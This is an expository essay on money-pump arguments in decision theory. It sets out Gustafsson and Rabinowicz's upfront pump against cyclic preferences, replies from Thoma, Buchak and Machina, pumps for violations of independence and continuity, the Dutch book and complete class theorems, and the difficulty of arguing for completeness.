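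For some years, many philosophers thought the argument failed against agents with foresight. Then Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described an exploiter who makes three offers in all and, whenever the agent refuses one, repeats it at the next stage. At the last stage, she will accept whatever he offers, because she prefers it to what she has. Accepting at the second stage therefore leads to A⁻ rather than B if she holds C, and to B rather than C if she still holds A. She prefers what accepting leads to in both cases, so she accepts. Accepting at the first stage then leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B, so she accepts there too and ends up paying for the A she started with.

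This pump works only if the agent predicts that she would choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Critics had already found this weakness in backward induction generally. Suppose she thinks that accepting the first trade would be a mistake, and that after one mistake she would probably make others and finish with C. She then expects C if she accepts and B if she refuses, so she refuses and escapes the pump. Her prediction is consistent because she expects to choose badly only after a bad choice.

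### The upfront money pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness by changing the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A. The exploiter first offers to leave her with A for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A. If she refuses that too, he offers her C in exchange for A. Accepting any offer ends the series.

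The table works backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | C | A | Takes C, which she prefers to A |
| Swap A for B | B | C, because she would accept the offer of C | Takes B, which she prefers to C |
| Pay a fee to keep A | A⁻ | B, because she would accept the offer of B | Pays, because she prefers A⁻ to B |

She pays at once for the contract in her hand. In the dean's office, she would pay the dean $20 to stop making her offers.

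She pays because she has foresight. An agent who considered only the current offer would refuse the fee, since she prefers A to A⁻, then refuse B, since she prefers A to B, and finally take C. She would lose nothing, although the standard pump would exploit her. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, complains that this point about foresight has "not quite caught on yet", and cites two philosophers who, in 2020 and 2022, still thought foresight was a sufficient defence.

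The upfront pump also requires the agent to have less trust in her future rationality. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, as long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose she could reach the offer of C without an irrational choice. She would then take C, and she would foresee this when deciding about B. Since she prefers B to C, refusing B would be irrational. This contradicts the supposition, so she can reach the offer of C only by making an irrational choice.

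Suppose that she could rationally refuse to pay the fee. She would still be rational when the exploiter offered her B, so she would accept it. But she would foresee accepting B, and she prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing the fee would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The proof does not rely on what she would do after a mistake.

The loss can also be large. Suppose the agent will pay one cent more for a contract she prefers, however much she has already paid. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz arrange a series of offers that begins with the full professorship for a fee of $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, she can have B for one cent less, then C for one cent less than that, and so on down to C for a single cent. By the same reasoning as before, she accepts the first offer and pays the million dollars, so the exploiter has to make only one of the more than a hundred million possible offers in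 the series.

The same argument works for longer cycles with more steps. The exploiter still asks for the fee first and then offers the other options in turn. The argument does not apply to the coffee drinkers, whose preferences violate transitivity without being cyclic. Gustafsson uses further money pumps for them and for the other axioms.

Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tried to do without backward induction. His agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and may trade a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B plus a fee for one of A. She prefers to accept each trade whatever she does about the others, and if she accepts all three, she has what she started with, minus the fee. The argument works only if how much she wants another unit of a good doesn't depend on how many she has, which may be true of some goods but hardly of professorships. Her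 choice about one trade must also not affect her choices about the others, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this condition holds.

### The premises

The case against cycles in *Money-Pump Arguments* combines the upfront pump with six premises:

- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept by walking away from every offer. This makes the payment a sign of irrationality.
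- A margin in every preference: if an agent prefers X to Y, she also prefers some souring of X to Y. This guarantees that there is a fee she will pay. Without it, someone could have cyclic preferences and never give up a cent for any of them.
- Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. This is why the agent would take C at the last offer, whatever she had planned or turned down before.
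- Backward induction, at points she can reach without an irrational choice. This carries the prediction about the last offer back to the first.
- Invulnerability: if certain preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. This extends the verdict to people who never meet an exploiter.
- Possibility: an agent with these preferences could actually face these offers.

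Separability and backward induction require the agent to pay the fee, but unexploitability forbids it, so she violates a requirement of rationality whatever she does. Invulnerability then implies that her preferences are irrational.

If a person cares only about things that come in indivisible units, even the smallest possible fee might be larger than her margin. Gustafsson's answer is to charge her a small chance of having to pay the fee instead. The exploiter is then no longer certain to get her money, but he still risks nothing.

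The combination of the other premises is more controversial. In 2020 Johanna Thoma objected that they rely on two different ideas of serving one's preferences. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should aim for whatever she most prefers among the options still open to her, whereas unexploitability makes sense if she should do well by her preferences over the options that were open at the beginning. Gustafsson replies that we can accept both ideas because they never conflict for an agent who maximises expected utility. This shows that an agent can satisfy both, but not that rationality requires her to. Someone who rejects either one can keep her cyclic preferences, and defenders of such preferences have tried rejecting each.

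### Was paying a mistake?

Several philosophers, including Lara Buchak, have argued that the agent who pays has done nothing wrong. At the first offer she cannot secure A for free, because she cannot make her later self refuse C. Her real choice is between A⁻ and B, and she takes the one she prefers.

Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves. The only thing that prevents her from walking away with A is that she would want B and C when the exploiter offered them, and she would want them because her preferences are cyclic.

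Brian Hedden has compared such an agent with the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who each act rationally can both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but we do not conclude that their preferences are irrational. Perhaps the agent's present and future selves are in the same position. But the dilemma arises because the two players want different things, whereas the agent has the same preferences at every step. She also knows everything her earlier self has done. One would therefore expect her to be better able than the two players to avoid the bad outcome.

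Rabinowicz accepts that foresight does not protect people with cyclic preferences, but he denies that this proves them irrational, because whether an attitude is rational depends on the grounds for it as well as on its consequences. He compares a case about belief, in which Ann has good reason to expect that somebody will brainwash her tomorrow into doubting a well-supported claim. She should not lower her confidence now to match her future doubts. Yet Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookmaker can exploit this mismatch by offering her bets today and tomorrow that each look good when she takes them but together guarantee a loss. Ann's present beliefs are reasonable although they expose her to exploitation, so cyclic preferences might be reasonable too.

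The comparison is imperfect, because Ann expects to become irrational and we can blame her losses on the brainwashing. The agent in the upfront pump expects to stay rational and to want the same things throughout, so we can blame only her preferences. Still, Rabinowicz is right that a loss does not by itself show what is wrong with the attitude that led to it. The two philosophers' joint paper on the upfront pump leaves open whether vulnerability to it shows any irrationality.

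### Rare offers and endless ones

Hardly anyone meets an exploiter who knows their preferences and has three suitable offers ready. This would be a serious objection if the argument were a warning about losing money, but Gustafsson claims only that rationality shouldn't depend on luck. If the candidate's preferences would be irrational in the dean's office, they are also irrational at home, where nobody is offering her anything. How often inconsistent choosers actually lose out is a separate question.

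David Lewis defended arguments about exploitable beliefs in a similar way. He conceded that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", referring to the Dutch book, philosophers' name for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. For Lewis, the bets matter because they reveal that someone holds contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. The underlying fault is harder to name for cyclic preferences. In 2013 Gustafsson proposed that it is the coffee drinker's problem of finding no option satisfactory when all three are on offer. Levy objects that a person's preferences between two options at a time do not settle what she prefers when choosing among all three. She might then see them differently, or pick one at random, and be content with it. The upfront pump avoids this difficulty because every offer in it is a choice between two things. But if the argument depends on the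 trades, they are not just an illustration of a fault that we could have found without them.

Another objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much, because an agent can also be pumped through a preference nobody thinks irrational, that of more money over less. Suppose an exploiter offers an agent with this preference a dollar to make a trade, then another dollar to make a second trade, and so on without end. She can stop whenever she likes and keep what she has received, but if she never stops, she must give it all back and pay a fee. Each extra dollar seems worth taking, so she would accept every offer and end up paying for what she already had.

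If she foresees the later offers, rationality does not require her to accept every offer. Suppose it did. At the first offer, she would predict that accepting leads to paying the fee, whereas refusing leaves her where she is. She ought then to refuse, which contradicts the supposition. Gustafsson argues, using a slightly stronger form of backward induction, that rationality does not even permit her to accept them all.

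Wherever she stops, she still misses out on another dollar. The principle of unexploitability therefore forbids only paying for what one could have kept, not failing to collect an available benefit. It is less clear what she should do. Gustafsson tentatively suggests refusing the very first dollar, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary and she would have no reason to stop when she reached it. This is hard to accept, since an arbitrary million dollars is surely better than nothing. But the difficulty comes from having infinitely many offers, and the argument against cyclic preferences uses only three. Someone who finds the advice absurd could limit the premises to finite series without weakening that argument.

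### Sticking to a plan

The economist and philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that she adopts a plan and carries it out even at points where she would otherwise have chosen differently. In the upfront pump, she ends up with A by resolving to refuse every offer. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a plan could have this effect. On one of them, the plan determines her choice only when she does not prefer to abandon it, so it does not help an agent who prefers C to A.

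She might change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that C no longer tempts her. She then escapes the money pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which Gustafsson counts as a victory for money-pump arguments.

The plan might instead bind her, as the ropes bound Odysseus to the mast. But an agent who can bind herself has an option that the upfront pump did not include. If we add that option, the exploiter can make it costly enough that she prefers to pay his fee. Also, making a plan does not normally remove a person's ability to break it.

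She might also come to care about the plan itself, or about not being a victim. Some philosophers call this a preference about her preferences, but if it affects what she does, it is one of the things she cares about and so belongs in the description of the outcomes. At the last offer, she would be choosing between "C, having broken my plan" and "A, having kept it", and she could prefer the second. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. Keeping the plan does not make up for anything, and even when she adopted it, she would rather have ended up with C than with A. Similarly, once she has lost the chance to keep A for free, she has no reason to refuse a good trade just because it completes a money pump, as she would have no reason to finish a bad meal just because she had paid for it.

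In the upfront pump, though, she has lost nothing when the exploiter first asks for his fee, so her wish to avoid paying for what she already has looks less like a fixation on the past. Gustafsson answers that she already knows she will not keep A for free, because she would accept B. This answer assumes that she will follow her preference when the exploiter offers B, which a resolute agent denies.

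On the boldest account, which is also the closest to McClennen's idea, the agent still prefers C to A at the last offer but keeps A anyway. The defence is that her plan gets her A for free, while an agent who cannot stick to a plan pays for it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason at the start, but that at the last offer the fee is no longer in question. She is then choosing only between C and A, and she prefers C. This reply is natural, but it restates separability, which a resolute agent rejects. Making progress requires asking whether there is a reasonable way to choose over a whole series of offers.

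### A defence of cyclic preferences

People can have better reasons for cyclic preferences than liking round trips. Rabinowicz describes a buyer choosing among three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She cannot tell very similar shades apart. To her, the second box looks the same as the first except for a nicer blue, the third looks the same as the second except for a nicer green, and the first looks the same as the third except for a nicer red. Her preferences form a cycle because she prefers one box to another if it is better in one respect and equal in the rest. Rabinowicz also extends the job seeker's rule to a hundred options and a hundred criteria, where each preference in the cycle is for an option that is better than the other on 99 criteria.

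If cyclic preferences are reasonable, their defenders still have to explain how someone who has them should act. Arif Ahmed suggested a modest rule that he called self-regulation. Whenever she can, the agent avoids choices that could lead to something she would never have picked from everything available at the start. Under this rule, she should refuse the fee in the upfront pump.

Gustafsson designed another pump for agents who follow this rule. The agent holds a ticket with an equal chance of each of the three contracts. The exploiter offers to let her keep the ticket for $20, with no further trades. If she refuses, she draws a contract, and he then offers to swap it for the one she prefers to it for $40. She would accept whichever contract she drew. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves her with an equal chance of each contract, minus $40, so she would rather pay the $20. Self-regulation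 does not help, because paying and refusing both lead to a prospect that she would not have picked at the start.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, describes a bolder rule that also governs the last choice. It applies the Uncovered-Choice Rule to the whole series of offers. As with the cups of coffee, that rule allows A, B or C but not A⁻, and rationality requires the agent to choose accordingly, even against a preference. In the upfront pump, she can reach each allowed outcome only by choosing against her preference exactly once. To get B, she must refuse the fee although she prefers A⁻ to B. To get C, she must refuse B although she prefers it to C. To keep A, she must refuse C although she prefers it to A. The same rule lets the ticket holder decline the $40 trade.

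Thoma defends letting a preference decide except when following it would cost money, though this may look like cheating. She argues that anyone with cyclic preferences already has to choose against a preference at times. If the candidate is offered all three contracts at once, she has to take one although she prefers another, and there is nothing strange about doing the same when the contracts arrive one at a time.

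Thoma's rule is the best reply to the money pump, because it lets the agent keep both her preferences and her money. Unlike Rabinowicz's reply, it also explains what is wrong with paying. Rabinowicz grants that a resolute agent can avoid exploitation, but he thinks we should assess the rationality of each action separately, so rationality does not require her to be resolute. However, Thoma's rule requires giving up separability. Two agents with the same preferences could each face a simple choice between C and A, and rationality could require one of them to keep A because of offers she has already refused. Gustafsson finds this incredible, though people who value keeping their resolutions may not.

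Thoma herself doubts that rational choice ultimately has to serve preferences. On her view, a person starts from the things she cares about, such as money and freedom from pain, and a preference between two options is her attempt to sum them up, which she can get wrong. Paying for A is then irrational because it leaves her with less money and nothing in return, and it would be irrational even if she preferred A⁻ to A.

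Chrisoula Andreou takes a related position in *Choosing Well* (2023). She argues that people also judge options to be poor, good or great, and that a rational person does not let a series of choices leave her in a lower category than necessary. This rule is sensible for the self-torturer, who can stop while his situation is still good. It helps the candidate little, since a professorship that costs $20 is still great, and Andreou adds a separate principle against ending up with something that is worse than an available option in one respect and otherwise the same.

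If preferences are summaries that can be wrong, some cycles have a simpler explanation. The candidate cares about pay and prestige, and she reaches her three verdicts by ignoring a $500 difference twice and then counting a $1,000 difference in full. At least one of those verdicts is probably wrong about how much the money matters to her. She could avoid losing money to the dean by following Thoma's rule, but she would do better to work out how much prestige $500 is worth to her.

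## From avoiding cycles to maximising expected utility

If the candidate works out how much prestige is worth to her, her cycle disappears, but she may still be far from maximising expected utility. When an agent's preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycle, we can number the options so that whatever she prefers gets the higher number. But an option can get a higher number without being preferred. The drinker who cares only about the taste of her coffee prefers three lumps of sugar to one and is indifferent between neighbouring cups. The scores 1, 2 and 3 respect her only preference, but they also rank three lumps above two, which she does not prefer. A utility function must give one option a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it, so ruling out cycles is not enough to give her one. An expected-utility function requires independence and continuity as well.

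The full versions of the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments* assume completeness, so the agents discussed below can always rank any two options or find them equally good.

### Turning intransitivity into a cycle

The upfront money pump fails against the taste-only drinker because it needs three strict preferences and she has one. A cruder pump can still work. She pays to exchange one lump for three, then exchanges three for two and two for one because she is indifferent each time, so she has paid to end up with the cup she started with. The forum post *Money pumping* argues that, given completeness and some other conditions, only transitive preferences rule out every such sequence. But she doesn't have to trade between cups she finds equally good, so she can avoid the loss without changing her preferences.

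One way to compel her is to charge for sugar. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost 1 cent and three cost 2 cents. She prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because each pair tastes the same and the smaller amount costs less. But she prefers three to one, because she can taste that difference and would gladly pay 2 cents for it. Her preferences now form a cycle, so the upfront pump works.

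This method assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a small charge to one will always make her prefer the other. That assumption is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1, even though she would prefer a free Boston trip to one that cost $1. A defender of transitivity cannot show that she is irrational by assuming that the dollar must make her prefer Austin. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference is a failure to compare the two trips, and that arguing against it requires a different money pump.

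In 2010 he had proposed a method that avoids the problem. Instead of cups, the exploiter offers the drinker gambles on a wheel that can stop on red, white or blue.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| G₂ | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |
| G₃ | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |

On red and white, she is indifferent between the cups that G₁ and G₂ give her, but on blue G₁ gives her three lumps and G₂ gives her one. G₁ is never worse and sometimes better, so by dominance she prefers it. For the same reason, she prefers G₂ to G₃ because of the cups they give on white, and G₃ to G₁ because of the cups they give on red. These preferences form a cycle, so the exploiter can use the upfront pump on the gambles. The method also works on the drinker who prefers one lump to two and two to three but is indifferent between one and three.

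The traveller who can't choose between Austin and Boston violates transitivity without violating dominance, so this method doesn't assume transitivity in arguing against her. But it comes close to assuming independence, since it requires the drinker to judge gambles one colour at a time. That looks circular, because Gustafsson's argument for independence relies on transitivity. He replies that he can deal with the usual counterexamples to dominance without using transitivity.

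Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but doubts that suitable gambles always exist. The exploiter who builds the wheel cannot control what the drinker believes about it. If she is convinced that it never stops on red, she has no reason to prefer G₃ to G₁, and the cycle disappears. Mongin calls what remains a well-behaved ordering. That seems too generous, because without red, G₁ and G₃ always give her cups that taste the same, so she should be indifferent between them even though she prefers G₁ to G₂ and G₂ to G₃. In any case, Gustafsson needs only a possible situation in which the drinker trusts the wheel.

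Mongin's deeper objection is that preferences can depend on the event that decides the gamble. He imagines a climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061), who does not know how fit he will be in a year. The climber will find all three equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in poor shape. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if his fitness is fair, and even then he will be indifferent between peaks of similar height. Gambles that depend on his fitness therefore give him too few strict preferences to form a cycle. Mongin argues that using a coloured wheel instead doesn't help, because each colour leaves the climber's fitness, and so his preferences, undetermined.

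The exploiter could wait until the morning of the climb, when the climber knows that his fitness is fair and only the wheel is left to chance. This seems to answer the example. Waiting would not help against somebody whose preferences changed with every device an exploiter could use. Mongin claims only that the argument has a restricted scope, not that it is invalid.

### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

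An agent can violate independence even if her preferences are transitive. Suppose Ann prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30, as many of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option. Since she prefers the sure $30 in the first pair, independence requires her to prefer the 25% chance of $30 in the second.

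An exploiter gives her a ticket for a game with two stages. There is a 75% chance that the game ends at the first stage and she gets nothing. If she reaches the second stage, the ticket pays $30. For 10 cents, he offers to replace the $30 with an 80% chance of $45. That turns her overall 25% chance of $30 into a 20% chance of $45, so she pays. If she then reaches the second stage, he offers her the sure $30 back for another 10 cents. She prefers it to an 80% chance of $45, so she pays again.

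| | Game ends at stage one (75%) | Ann reaches stage two (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her first ticket | $0 | $30 |
| She swaps and swaps back | −$0.10 | $29.80 |

She is worse off in both cases. But if she knows about both offers, she will refuse the first, because she foresees that she would swap back and have paid for nothing.

As with cycles, the exploiter can profit despite her foresight by charging her to make no further offers. This time she starts with the ticket that amounts to a 20% chance of $45, and he asks for 10 cents. If she refuses and reaches the second stage, he will offer her $30 in exchange for her 80% chance of $45, and she knows she would accept. Refusing therefore gives her a 25% chance of $30, while paying gives her a 20% chance of $45, less 10 cents. She prefers the second, so she pays. She could have kept the same ticket for free by turning down both offers,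 so she loses 10 cents whatever happens.

Both versions assume that Ann multiplies the probabilities of the two stages. Most people in Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game did not, and treated the $30 as certain from the start. Someone who does this prefers the $30 both before and after the first stage, so she has no reason to pay to change her choice and avoids the loss, but she violates invariance.

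The pump also shows less than the axiom requires. It rules out a reversal of Ann's preference, but she might prefer the sure $30 to the 80% chance of $45 and be indifferent between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Gustafsson closes this gap by reducing the $30 to $29.99. If Ann still prefers the sure sum, and now prefers the 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $29.99, she has reversed her preference. This step uses transitivity and the principle that a chance of $30 is better than the same chance of $29.99.

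### Allais's choices and Ellsberg's urn

Allais's original example has larger prizes and four lotteries.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂, because they would hate to give up a certain million, and L₄ to L₃, because both are unlikely to pay out and L₄ has the bigger prize. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, because L₁ and L₂ have the same payoff in the last column, as do L₃ and L₄, and in the other columns L₁ is identical to L₃ and L₂ to L₄.

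Gustafsson has a money pump for these preferences too. Suppose Ann has them, and holds a ticket that gives her L₂ or L₃ on the toss of a coin. The exploiter asks for $1 to leave her alone. If she refuses, then after the toss he will offer her L₁ for L₂, or L₄ for L₃, at a price of $2. She would accept either offer, so refusing leads to an even chance of L₁ or L₄, less $2. But consider what the two tickets contain:

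L₂ or L₃: 5% chance of $5 million, 50% chance of $1 million, 45% chance of nothing.

L₁ or L₄: 5% chance of $5 million, 50% chance of $1 million, 45% chance of nothing.

Ann is choosing between paying $1 and paying $2 for the same chances. She pays $1, although she could have kept her ticket for free. Disliking risk gives her no reason to prefer the higher price, so it does not protect her.

In Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. With a $100 prize for a winning bet, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn, so cancellation requires people to ignore that outcome when choosing between them. They seem instead to prefer bets whose chances they know. Gustafsson argues that the same money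 pump works on people with these preferences.

### Risks already run

In each of these pumps, the exploiter relies on what Ann would choose after a chance event. He assumes separability, the premise that only what can still happen matters to a choice. Economists often call this premise consequentialism, which Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes as ignoring the history in the decision tree. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* defines consequentialism as the view that a person should judge an act solely by its possible consequences. Separability is a natural premise for anyone who holds that view, because nothing Ann does at the second stage can change what happened at the first.

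The premise leads to independence. At the start, Ann wants to plan on keeping her 80% chance of $45 if she reaches the second stage, because that plan gives her a 20% chance overall. Following the plan means turning down a sure $30 when only those two options remain. But if she were offered the same two options without an earlier stage, she would take the $30, so she must abandon either her plan or separability. An agent who never has to abandon either must satisfy independence.

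In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that an agent like Ann should abandon separability. On his view, a risk she has run can still affect how she ranks her remaining options after she has come through it. At the second stage, she should still think of those options as parts of the whole game, a 20% chance of $45 against a 25% chance of $30. She then keeps her ticket, as she planned, and never pays the exploiter.

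Lara Buchak, who defended Allais's preferences in a 2013 book, addresses why anyone would want them in the first place. She allows a rational agent to care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. For a gamble that gives a good outcome with probability p and a bad one otherwise, her theory gives the value

u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)],

where r is a function that reflects how much weight the agent puts on a given chance of doing better than the worst. An expected-utility maximiser has r(p) = p. Suppose instead that Ann's utility equals her winnings in dollars and that r(p) = (p + p³) ÷ 2. Then r(0.8) = 0.656, r(0.25) = 0.133 and r(0.2) = 0.104, which gives:

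- Sure $30: 30.0
- 80% chance of $45: 29.5
- 25% chance of $30: 4.0
- 20% chance of $45: 4.7

These are Ann's preferences, and they come from one consistent rule, which never favours a lower chance of the better prize over a higher chance of it. Gustafsson stresses that Buchak accepts a dominance principle stronger than the one his money pump for Allais's preferences uses, so she cannot avoid the pump by rejecting dominance. That leaves her the two responses available to agents with cyclic preferences, which are to stick to a plan or to deny that paying was a mistake.

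Gustafsson would answer Machina much as he answers resolute agents. If Ann cares about a risk she has run, her concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $30 may feel worse than winning nothing in a game she never expected to win. Once we describe those as two different outcomes, the 75% chance of "nothing" no longer mixes the same outcome into both options, and Ann may not have violated independence. This answer covers people who act from fear of disappointment, but not someone who feels no disappointment and ranks gambles as wholes. Gustafsson has to rely on separability alone against such a person. Machina's agent loses no money, so he cannot use the threat of loss to persuade her to accept separability.

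### Why continuity gets only an approximation

Someone violates continuity if she prefers two candy bars to one, prefers either to sudden death, and will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. If she had two bars and a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, she would give up half a bar to remove the risk, and she would give up the same amount to remove any smaller risk. An exploiter who offers to remove the risk therefore gets half a bar however small the risk is, and almost never has to do anything in return.

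He does give her something, though, because he removes a risk she cares about. She is not paying for what she could have kept for free, so Gustafsson claims only "almost a money-pump argument". He has to add the principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount to exchange a prospect for one that is arbitrarily likely to turn out the same. He finds this principle compelling but concedes that it may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one already has.

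The obvious objection is that she regards death as infinitely worse than missing a candy bar, so giving up half a bar is worthwhile. Gustafsson replies that an agent with infinite differences of this kind would accept any finite loss for the slightest improvement in the chances, which seems fanatical. But he grants that infinite differences might justify such fanaticism, so his argument is convincing only for agents who don't have them.

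An agent can avoid every sure loss without maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent always prefers the prospect with the lower chance of the worst outcome, and considers the next worst outcome only when those chances are equal. Gustafsson, citing Kowalczyk, notes that a rule of this type satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity, and that no money pump can lead an agent who follows it to a sure loss.

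### The Dutch book theorem

People sometimes cite two theorems about avoiding loss as though they filled these gaps. The older one, the Dutch book theorem, concerns degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure an agent's confidence. Suppose an agent will buy or sell any bet at a price equal to the prize multiplied by her degree of belief that the bet will win. A bookmaker can then find a set of bets that guarantees her a loss if and only if her degrees of belief violate the laws of probability.

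For example, suppose Ann is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 50% confident that it won't. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, for $6, and another that pays $10 if it stays dry, for $5. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she ends up with

10 − 6 − 5 = −$1

whatever the weather. If her two figures added up to 90%, he would buy both tickets from her for $9 and collect $10. If they add up to 100%, the tickets cost $10 together and he has no sure profit. A companion result covers changes of belief, and gives a similar guarantee of loss to an agent who plans to respond to evidence by anything other than the standard rule for updating probabilities.

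Neither result constrains Ann's preferences. She could have faultless beliefs about the weather and still have cyclic preferences among her holidays. The theorem also assumes that she prices each bet in strict proportion to its probability and its prize, and that two bets are worth the sum of their prices. A person who prefers $30 for sure to an 80% chance of $45 does not price bets like that, so an argument for expected utility cannot simply make the same assumption.

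### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the other theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent who doesn't know which state the world is in, and it uses a table of how well each option would turn out in each state. Suppose Ann is going for a walk.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 7 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Raincoat | 2 | 8 |

No single option is better than the raincoat in both columns. But if she tosses a coin to choose between the umbrella and taking nothing, she averages 3 in the rain and 8.5 in the dry, which beats the raincoat in both. The raincoat also never has the highest expected utility, whatever the probability of rain. If that probability is p, the expected utilities are 7 − p for the umbrella, 10 − 10p for taking nothing and 8 − 6p for the raincoat. The raincoat beats the umbrella only when p is below 0.2, and beats taking nothing only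 when p is above 0.5.

The theorem extends this match to any problem with finitely many states and options in which the agent may choose at random. No alternative dominates the agent's policy if and only if the policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance. A policy here can include instructions for different observations, such as taking the umbrella if the barometer is falling.

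This result connects dominance with expected utility, but it starts from the numbers in the table. To fill in the table, Ann must already have complete and transitive preferences over the results, and she must be willing to average the numbers when she tosses the coin. If she could not rank a soaking against the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, she could not fill in the table, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem adds a set of probabilities, which need not be her own. If she sets out with nothing, her choice fits any probability of rain up to one third, even if she thinks rain is likely.

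### What each argument borrows

The first three arguments in the table also rely on the general premises of money pumps.

| Requirement | Argument | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Upfront money pump | None beyond the general premises |
| Transitivity | Turning other intransitive preferences into cycles, then the upfront pump | Completeness; either that a small charge breaks every tie or that the agent obeys dominance for gambles |
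| Independence | Charging the agent to prevent a swap she would later accept | The agent multiplies chances through the stages; for the full axiom, also completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle |
| Continuity | A fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in risk | Completeness, transitivity and independence; a stricter ban on paying; no infinite differences in preference |
| Degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability | Dutch book theorem | The agent prices bets by belief times prize, and the prices add up |
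| Choices that fit some probabilities for the states | Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences, already in numerical form; choosing at random |
| Completeness | None of the above | Not applicable |

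## Completeness and options that cannot be ranked

Gustafsson's full arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so an agent who leaves some pairs of options unranked can resist those arguments. An argument for completeness must therefore come first, and it is the hardest of the four to make. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, a remark the philosopher Harvey Lederman quotes in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023).

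### A tie or a gap

An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent, which is consistent with completeness because she finds each at least as preferable as the other. Otherwise she has a preferential gap, which violates completeness because she finds neither at least as preferable as the other.

Slightly improving one of two options can show whether someone is indifferent between them or has a gap in her preferences. Suppose Ann is indifferent between two pots, each with ten dollar bills in it. If someone adds a dollar to one pot, she will prefer that one. Now suppose she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but still has no preference between it and the album. If she had been indifferent between the egg and the album, the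 dollar would have made her prefer the egg, so she has a gap.

When two options cannot be ranked, improving one of them can sometimes make it preferred. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) describes someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better, poetry is more fulfilling, and she has no precise rate for trading one against the other. To put numbers on this, suppose Ann scores law 8 for pay and 2 for fulfilment, and poetry 2 for pay and 8 for fulfilment. She is sure only that pay deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. She prefers one career to another if it scores higher at every weight in that range, which is the case whenever it scores higher at both 40% and 60%.

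| | Pay counts for 60% | Pay counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Poetry | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Law with a small raise (pay score 9) | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Law with a large raise (pay score 12) | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Law ranks higher at one end of the range and poetry at the other, so she cannot rank the two overall. She still cannot rank them after the small raise, but she can after the large one. Decision theorists usually represent incomplete preferences this way, with a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

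The sweetening test's one weakness is that it assumes transitivity. The traveller who stays undecided between Austin and Boston whether or not Boston costs a dollar could insist that she is indifferent both times and that her indifference isn't transitive. The test shows only that her preferences are not both complete and transitive. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly which conditions of rationality such a test needs to reveal incompleteness. It also finds that failing the test need not make rational choice impossible. This seems right, since Ann can still pick a career to which she prefers no other on offer.

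### Having to choose

Ann will eventually take either the egg or the album. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that economists have often defended completeness on this ground, by remarking that "people, in the end, make choices". On the revealed-preference view, even taking the egg one day and the album the next would show only that she is indifferent.

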